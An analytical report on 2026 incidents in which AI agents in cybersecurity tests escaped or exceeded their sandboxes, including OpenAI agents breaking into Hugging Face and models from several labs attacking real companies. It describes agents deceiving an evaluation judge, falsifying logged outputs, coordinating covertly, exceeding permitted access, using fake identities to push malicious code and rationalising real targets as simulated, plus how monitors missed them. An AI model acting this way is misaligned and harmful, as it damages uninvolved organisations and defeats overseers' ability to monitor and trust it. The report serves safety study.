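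The published scores from Zero Energy and from Irregular's tests are for OpenAI's models, so they don't supply the missing evidence about Mythos Preview. Few people could have supplied it, because Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners and official testers. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, external researchers had to work with public models instead.

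## OpenAI's models and Hugging Face: an escape that used an unknown flaw

We know much more about the escape that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Models taking a hacking test left their sandbox through an unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and two researchers from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune (2026) covered both. Together, the two accounts show what failed at most of the barriers. This incident is separate from one in Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models, which involved a mistaken connection to the internet.

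### What ExploitGym measures

The models were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built each task from a real flaw: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn the flaw into an attack that runs code the agent should not be able to run. Because the agent is given the flaw, the score mainly measures exploitation, although OpenAI describes the benchmark as a test of both discovering and exploiting flaws.

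Each target contains a flag. An attempt succeeds only if the agent captures the flag and a second AI model, acting as a judge, determines from the record that the agent used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues tested two judges on 58 attempts that people had also labelled. One judge's verdicts matched the human labels on all 58 attempts, and the other's matched on 56.

The table shows results for four models, each allowed two hours per task. The last column shows the results when Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on.

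| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 captured 43% of its flags without using the assigned flaw. Often an agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Wang and colleagues consider this a sign of capability, but they leave it out of the score because the other flaw may be much easier to exploit.

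Some of the tasks are impossible. Unlike the designers of SandboxEscapeBench, Wang and colleagues don't have a working solution for every task, because exploits for real software are so hard to write. They acknowledge that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Wijk and colleagues report that Wang's team puts the share at roughly 30% to 40%.

### A shared package service and a late alarm

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted the service internally, and it could connect to the outside. Agents in separate sandboxes shared it.

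| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs have reached the internet through the package service. Around this time, an internal team notices disallowed internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator rights over the service through an unknown flaw. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue. |
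| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down. OpenAI discovers the break-in, rebuilds the service and reports the flaw to JFrog. |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different unknown flaw. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to Hugging Face's incident. |

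The second alarm came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages inside the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At Hugging Face, they ran commands on 41 production machines, took full control of at least one server and copied four private code repositories. They went from their first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups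 of servers in less than 13 hours.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, with reduced safeguards.

### What each barrier says about skill

The sandbox consisted of several barriers that differed greatly in quality. The table also includes the barriers at Hugging Face and a later break-in at OpenAI.

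| Barrier | What gave way | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | A design choice to let them share one service | Weak |
| Virtual machine around the sandbox | OpenAI has not named the kind of weakness | Unclear |
| Block on internet access | An unknown flaw in the package service | Fairly strong |
| Hugging Face user accounts | Login tokens that had been left in public | Weak |
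| Hugging Face's servers | Flaws that the agents found there | Moderate |
| One of OpenAI's own servers, 19 July | A known flaw with a published exploit | Moderate to weak |

The agents could communicate because they were barely separated. The permissions an agent needed to install software also let it leave messages. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within hours of its first message, so it can't have been very hard to notice. The board is better evidence of initiative than of skill, since nobody had told the agents to look for one another.

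On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. This could have taken a lot of skill or very little, depending on the weakness they used. OpenAI's outgoing network controls then stopped the second agent when it tried to reach the internet directly, but it got out through the package service instead.

The flaw in the package service is the best evidence of skill, because the agents had no published instructions to follow. OpenAI describes at least four previously unknown flaws that agents exploited in the service between 26 June and 13 July, too many to put down to a single lucky find. But finding four in under three weeks suggests that the service was a weaker barrier than OpenAI had assumed. By the time the tests resumed after the rebuild, OpenAI had closed the June route and limited what agents could ask the service to do, yet agents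 got through again within about a day. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, the product was not designed to keep its users isolated from one another.

The research model had also practiced this kind of behavior in training. OpenAI trained it during the weeks when agents could already reach the internet through the package service, and later found that probing of the surrounding systems had increased over one of its training runs and had sometimes been rewarded. Mythos Preview had used its escape technique in training too, so practice may also help explain its escape, but for the research model, OpenAI has confirmed that training reinforced such behavior.

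The number of agents matters even more. In the lock-picking comparison, one escape in 100 attempts was already weak evidence of skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them shared what they found, so one agent's success could let the others out. The escape therefore shows that the research model could find unknown flaws, which many weaker models presumably cannot do. But it gives little information about how often one agent working alone would find one.

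At Hugging Face, the agents started with login tokens that users had exposed in public, which took patience to find. The later steps took more ability, though perhaps not much originality. Security researchers who studied the attack described the techniques as old ones that any capable human team would use, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. The attack was unusually fast. It was also conspicuous, which fits Irregular's later finding that OpenAI's models lag in evasion.

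On 19 July, agents used the known flaw to take over one of OpenAI's own servers, which OpenAI had not updated. They found a published exploit and adapted it to the server, which takes some skill but much less than discovering the flaw. The known flaw played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.

### A strong result or a badly built sandbox

People who call the escape a breakthrough emphasise the unknown flaw. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that the model had "outsmarted its creators" and exploited a previously undiscovered flaw in OpenAI's code. The flaw was actually in JFrog's product, which OpenAI hosted. OpenAI similarly calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and writes that such groups can successfully attack hardened production systems.

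According to the same Fortune article, it is unclear whether the flaws in this incident meet one of the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, which requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". A model might have to find a more severe kind, such as one that gives control of a kernel. The kernel attack of 19 July doesn't settle this, because it used a flaw that was already public.

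Many security specialists blame the sandbox. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident a "major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He argues that OpenAI put models trained to exploit software into an environment not designed for hostile code, and connected them all to one component with network access. He says sandbox designers have known for over 30 years to assume that someone will eventually break out, and to limit the damage in advance.

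Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy, a service that fetches outside files and keeps copies, was "entirely unnecessary". That goes a little too far, since Wang and colleagues also let agents install packages from a short list of approved sites, and some tasks require building a browser component. A fixed copy of the necessary packages, with no outside connection, might have been enough, though it would have taken more preparation. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to such an incident.

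Horatau's criticism explains why a single flaw was enough to reach the internet, but not how the agents found that flaw or the three others. Wildeford's description fits the discovery but not the weeks before it, when OpenAI's own monitoring worked and staff let the run continue. The agents were skilled, and the test environment was still a poor choice. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* combines the two views most sensibly. It calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but one with real implications well beyond the company.

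Comparing the two models could have helped settle the dispute. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. If OpenAI had launched equal numbers of each, a research-model agent would have been about 19 times as likely to join as a Sol agent. If only 5% of all agents ran on Sol, agents on either model would have been equally likely to join. OpenAI withheld some of the numbers needed to calculate these rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differed. Even with the full numbers, a difference could reflect skill, willingness to join, or both. Running an older model in a copy of the environment without the message board would provide a cleaner baseline.

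A GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack on Hugging Face's servers after a research-model agent had developed it, which hints at a difference between finding an attack and repeating one.

### Where METR and Redwood differ from OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They did not judge whether the safeguards were adequate, because that was outside the agreed scope. Their analysis therefore cannot resolve the disagreement between Horatau and Wildeford, but it changes the explanation of why the agents attacked.

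OpenAI describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which let them produce the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, writes that the agents worked this out in less than four hours.

The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to check how they had obtained the flag. They tried to deceive the judge, and many hoped that Hugging Face would hold clues to how it worked. They broke into the company largely to get round this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then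 look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

This difference affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better might be enough. If they wanted to make an impossible task look solved, the impossible task is a large part of the problem. OpenAI's own figures support Wijk and colleagues here. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that had been solved before. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. In 2024, o1-preview looked for another way when its target was down, and a much more capable model did the same here on a far larger scale.

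The two accounts also seem to disagree about the number of impossible tasks, but both figures may be right. The 30% to 40% estimate means that the assigned flaw cannot be exploited in 269 to 359 tasks, while OpenAI counts only 198 tasks that no model has solved. If both are right, models must have produced correct flags for at least 71 tasks without exploiting the assigned flaw, perhaps by using a different flaw or working out the flag. Without a judge, OpenAI would count these as ordinary solutions.

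The two accounts disagree more sharply about tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, about 7%. In each, an agent had made the record show something other than what its command returned. All the examples they noticed were small, obvious trials. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones the investigators received, and neither account explains this.

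The investigators report that they could not run the research model and that OpenAI could remove confidential information from their analysis, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out deception. The counts of messages and agents are probably sound, because the investigators could trace messages back to transcripts, but the interpretation of motives deserves more caution. The finding that agents already had the flags is firmer, since one agent extracted a real flag and confirmed that it matched.

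### A benchmark score that nobody can use

Finding the trick was clever and gave some evidence of capability, but the escape made the test's intended result worthless. Once an agent can produce a correct flag without an attack, a captured flag no longer shows whether the agent can exploit the assigned flaw, and the likelihood ratio for that skill falls towards 1.

These problems would distort the score in both directions. Flags obtained through other flaws, or produced without any attack, would make it too high. It would be too low because some agents refused to submit flags they believed a judge would reject, others risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group, and a large share of the runs on the board ended at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The usual margins of error would also be wrong, because agents with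 the same task worked together and so their attempts were not independent.

One entry in OpenAI's timeline shows how hard it can be to judge a test result. At 17:34 on 19 July, three minutes before staff began to stop the tests, an agent captured a flag by attacking a program's memory, the kind of work the test was meant to measure. Less than an hour earlier, an agent had taken control of its target machine. OpenAI does not say whether it was the same target. If it was, the flag can't count as an ordinary success.

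Some of the results may still be usable. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the main message board, and most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by any model, so excluding their records would remove few genuine successes. OpenAI could then have the remaining records judged as Wang and colleagues describe. The judges would need to check for other forms of cheating, since agents also misused the package service without posting messages.

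OpenAI has not announced any such repair. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and removed it from its index of evaluations. Its technical report gives no scores for the July runs and mentions no corrected or withdrawn scores. That leaves the status of earlier runs unclear, especially those from late June, when agents already had administrator rights over the package service. The scores that Wang and colleagues published in May are separate and come from runs with a two-hour limit and a judge.

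According to another article in Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently estimate how long a task the model could complete. This problem arose without any escape, so a stronger sandbox alone would not have made Sol's scores trustworthy.

### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was delaying the release of its Astra model while it strengthened its security, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The later technical report sets out the changes in more detail:

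- Untrusted code from models must run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and an independent one around the wider group of servers.
- High-risk tests may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service.
- OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace the services that sandboxes still need, and use its own models to search for weaknesses.
- Other AI models will monitor agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
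- Training will discourage cheating and unauthorised access, including in models meant only for research.

The second and third changes address the design choice that mattered most in July. The rule about pausing may be just as important. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. But on 27 June people received an alarm, traced it to the right test and let the test continue, so an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

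OpenAI also reports that the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but runs with safeguards off may still have to exclude those restraints. Cotra considers security alone a "losing battle" because the next models will be better at finding security flaws and may have the same motives.

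The plan does much less to improve measurement. It would not remove ExploitGym's impossible tasks or add the judge that the benchmark's paper describes as essential. Without those two changes, the same test in a perfect sandbox would still give agents a reason to cheat and would still count a flag as a success however they got it.

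## Tests mistakenly connected to the internet at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face. In other cases that came to light between July and September 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations without having to get past any barrier first. They were taking cybersecurity tests that should have been offline, but their machines were connected to the internet.

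One company, Irregular, operated the test environments in all these cases. ComplexDiscovery describes it as a Tel Aviv firm formerly called Pattern Labs and links it to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it also ran Google's test.

### The intrusions

| Developer | Model | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Runs affected |
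|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 24 July | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 24 July | 1 |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | April or later | 24 July | 1 |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not given | 29 July | Not given |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | Late July | Not given |
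| Google | Gemini | May | Late July | Not given |

Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its models were all looking for a flag in a fictional setting, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied its user records and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. The early version of Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine with a password it found there, and read one person's private information.

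In OpenAI's test, the model attacked a real website whose domain matched the invented target's name. It appeared to use a basic weakness and then found credentials for the same site (OpenAI, 2026). Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 changed a company's internal systems. Gemini got into three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information.

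### An open connection, a shared name and a dead end

Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic also calls the open connection a misconfiguration, but attributes it to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The same source said that such tests typically have internet access.

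A misunderstanding between the two companies is harder to catch than a wrong setting. An engineer can find a wrong setting by comparing the machine with the plan, but if the companies have different plans, each may check the machine against its own and find nothing wrong.

The internet connection alone would probably have done little harm. It mattered in the Opus 4.7, OpenAI and Gemini cases because the designers had given their fictional company a name that a real company was using. Nobody would have noticed the shared name on a sealed network. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as .test and .invalid for uses like this, so no real company can own an address with one of them.

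Like o1-preview in 2024, most of Anthropic's models had a reason to look beyond their intended targets. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on its target without finding the flag. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Mythos 5 still had its target, but it read instructions in the exercise for staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers meant this as the solution.

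Nor did the prompts say where the models could look for the flag. They said only that there was no internet access.

### Months without an alarm

The intrusion by the early Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months, and the Gemini intrusions for two to three months. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew the machines were online. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

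OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led to the discovery of the other incidents. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and began searching its own records. It found three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. According to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said the company had told all the relevant developers by late July.

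Google confirmed its case only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Anthropic admits that it had mostly reviewed a sample of test transcripts after the fact, and that it had especially overlooked third-party tests. More review might not have been enough, because when Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model's written reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

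### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or one in 23,501, led to an intrusion. This search missed a set of transcripts that included the early Opus 4.6 run. Anthropic found that run in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found no further case of similar severity.

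The wider search makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked other serious cases, although the search relied on one Claude model to judge the work of others. Its rate of seven runs in 481 million, or about one in 69 million, is a poor measure of how often models behave this way, because in most of those runs the model never had the chance to attack a real company.

A useful rate would count only the runs in which the internet was open and the intended task had stalled. Anthropic has not published the number of such runs, or said how many times Opus 4.7 took the exercise in which four runs attacked the same company. The attack rate would be 100% if it took the exercise four times and 1% if it took it 400 times.

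Anthropic later built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area and ran each model on them 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The rate would probably be lower in an ordinary broken exercise, because here an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behavior. Still, one in 23,501 badly understates the chance that Claude attacks a stranger during a test that is both broken and online.

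OpenAI's account and the statements from Meta and Google give no count of runs reviewed or affected, so readers can't tell whether those companies' models do this more or less often than Claude.

### Little evidence of skill

Reaching the internet is no evidence of escape skill here, because there was no barrier to get past. Some of Anthropic's models did have to look for the connection. Opus 4.7's machine was online directly, but Mythos 5 used credentials it had found in the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it had been told to attack. These steps took some exploring, as any capture-the-flag exercise requires, but none of them defeated a control, and Anthropic says the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

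Headlines about a "breakout" by Gemini are therefore misleading. In SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck is more careful, contrasting OpenAI's escape with the open internet connection at Anthropic. He overstates slightly when he calls OpenAI's environment genuinely sealed, because it had a package service.

How much attack skill the intrusions show depends on how well the victims had protected their systems. The weak passwords and exposed credentials suggest that these systems were not very well protected. As a rough baseline, the early version of Opus 4.6 also got into a real system, although the released version did far worse on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview. If models with such different abilities can all get into systems like these, intrusions are a poor way to compare their skill.

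The research model also had many systems to choose from. If it tried a technique that works on only one system in 3,000 against 9,000 systems, it would get into at least one about 95% of the time. Its success is stronger evidence that badly protected systems are easy to find, which is worrying in itself, than that the model is a good attacker.

The victims' failure to notice is weaker evidence about stealth than what happened where somebody was watching. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. The Mythos 5 run is most impressive for its persistence, as the model took well over a thousand actions to try to get the package published, including attempts to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for one.

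The scores from these runs are hard to use. Once the research model's target had shut down, the model could not have captured the flag however skilled it was, so its failure there is not evidence about its hacking ability. The same is true of the early Opus 4.6, except that the model had caused the problem itself. Scores from ordinary runs on the same machines may overstate ability, because a model with internet access can download tools or look up solutions that the designers assumed it wouldn't have. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its account whether any published score came from the connected machines.

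### Anthropic's change of mind

The runs are more informative about conduct. In July, Anthropic initially judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between what a model does and what its developers want. Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and called the behavior misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

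Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then decided it was in a simulation. To test that belief, Anthropic took the results the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run.

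Anthropic also changed the evidence and restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. It carried on about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those restarts.

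When the model did admit to some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model took back the admission, and in 7% it stopped or did less. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1% or 2% when challenged, without any new evidence.

Interpretability tools, which are meant to read a model's internal state directly, gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. Anthropic was judging its own products and relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

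### The effect of a false briefing

The gap between 79% and 1% is less damning than it looks, because the fresh copies received each result without the earlier context, including the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. A model that relies on its prompt should give less weight to signs of a real network, at least at first.

A false briefing can excuse a model for dismissing the first sign that a network is real, but hardly for dismissing dozens. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is 99% sure its prompt is right, and that each sign is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, one sign raises the probability that the network is real from 1% to 9%, two raise it to 50%, and three to 91%.

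This calculation treats the signs as independent, but in a good simulation they are not. A designer who copies one feature of the internet will probably copy others, and Anthropic noted in July that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details. But few designers would expect a player to hunt for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. By that stage, Mythos 5 had good reason to ask whether it was still in the exercise, but it never tested this systematically. The research model did run such tests and still reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic replayed that stretch of the run, the model concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated.

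The briefing can't explain Opus 4.7's conduct in the same way, because that model recognised the company was real. It assumed the company was taking part in the exercise, since the name matched and it could reach the site. The table shows how often it acted against the company when Anthropic restarted the run with different additions.

| What Anthropic added | Restarts with any action against the company | Restarts that went beyond reading |
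|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a rule stopped the attack. The original prompt falsely said the model had no internet access when it should have set a rule about what the model was allowed to do. A model that then found a connection broke no instruction by using it. Anthropic now wants test prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.

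However, the effect of a reminder fades quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic told it to stay within the exercise immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. A rule stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore be much weaker than these short experiments suggest. The most direct test would be a complete rerun in which only the original briefing differed, but Anthropic did not report one.

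The models also had nobody to ask, because no human took part during the runs, and they had no reliable way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented it. The research model's prompt did not include an option to stop. When Anthropic added one and restarted the run at the point where the target had disappeared, the model gave up every time within four turns. Much of the models' apparent determination to attack may therefore have come from trying to finish a task they had no other way to end.

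### Where the fault lay

Many people blamed the testers. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the Meta case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's and did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Kerns writes that the details of the Gemini case point to human error. McKerchar writes in the security company Sophos's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic's incidents carry the same lessons as OpenAI's, which he had called more a story about containment than about an attacker.

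Irregular's statement is accurate, but it is about skill. Whether a model escaped a sandbox does not affect whether it should have gone on to attack a company it had good reason to think was real. The statement also omits the developers' share of the blame. Anthropic wrote the prompt containing the false claim, and it accepts that either company could have prevented the incidents by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended.

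A fault in the setup can still expose a fault in the model. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to put several models in the same position. When restarted from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. The connection, the prompt and the preceding events were identical, so the difference must lie in the models. Anthropic attributes some of it to leaving out a set of tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it trained Mythos 5. It did so partly because employees found the resulting version more usable, and now calls this a mistake.

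The ranking changes with the situation, though. At the point where the research model began to engage its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave a simulated sandbox 70% of the time and Mythos 5 59% of the time, yet Anthropic considers Mythos 5 an outlier and says it was the model most likely to try.

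In the simulated tests, the models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that some or all of their surroundings were fake. They were right this time, unlike in the original incidents. A model that behaves badly only in simulations might be harmless if it could reliably tell when it was in one, but Mythos 5 and the research model could not.

Good behaviour in these incidents should be judged as carefully as bad behaviour. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that its research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been luck. The Straits Times reports that Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said Gemini stopped in all three of its cases once it realised that the companies were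 real. Replaying those moments would show whether Gemini reliably stops.

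## The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its own incident

Restarting a run from a chosen moment can show which parts of a flawed setup mattered. UK AISI did this on a large scale after its own cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026. The institute had given its models internet access on purpose, so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, whereas the companies' test machines had been online by mistake. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

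### Nineteen actions in ten runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, a model acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 did this in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are less certain than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left behind.

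In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then inferred that its target obtained software from the code-sharing site GitHub, and picked a project whose developer was not involved in the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and used fake identities to pressure the developer into accepting it. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm in this or any other run.

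The incident is not evidence of escape skill, because the test allowed open internet access. The institute reports that no model tried to break out of its virtual machine. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the lack of filters.

UK AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the attacks. Nobody had told the models to keep away from real people. In some runs, the prompt also mistakenly banned the model from a network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that 10 Mythos 5 runs had this fault, and that the model tried the forbidden route in 7 of them. But the institute also saw attacks on outsiders in runs with a correct prompt. Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the exercise, since it called them "personas". We can't separate these explanations from one transcript, because several of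 the conditions were present together.

### Restarting the worst run

The institute introduced its follow-up in an October blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments and describe them in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs the testing software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers used this feature to replay the worst run. They took its record up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, produced a summary and edited it. They then gave the edited summary to a model, which continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented realistic responses to the model's commands, none of which reached a real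 system.

The researchers wrote 16 edits that suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They added the edits in random combinations of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16, and ran each model 25 times at each of these nine levels, or 225 times in total. Separately, they asked the models whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

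The edits changed Mythos 5's answers, but its attack rate stayed the same however many edits the researchers added. With about four in place, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs with all 16 edits in place.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it didn't know the developer was real. If the edits had lowered its attack rate just to 90%, there would have been only a 7% chance of it attacking in all 25 runs. Adding edits in batches usually makes it hard to tell which ones had an effect, but that hardly matters for Mythos 5, because the edits had no effect however many were added.

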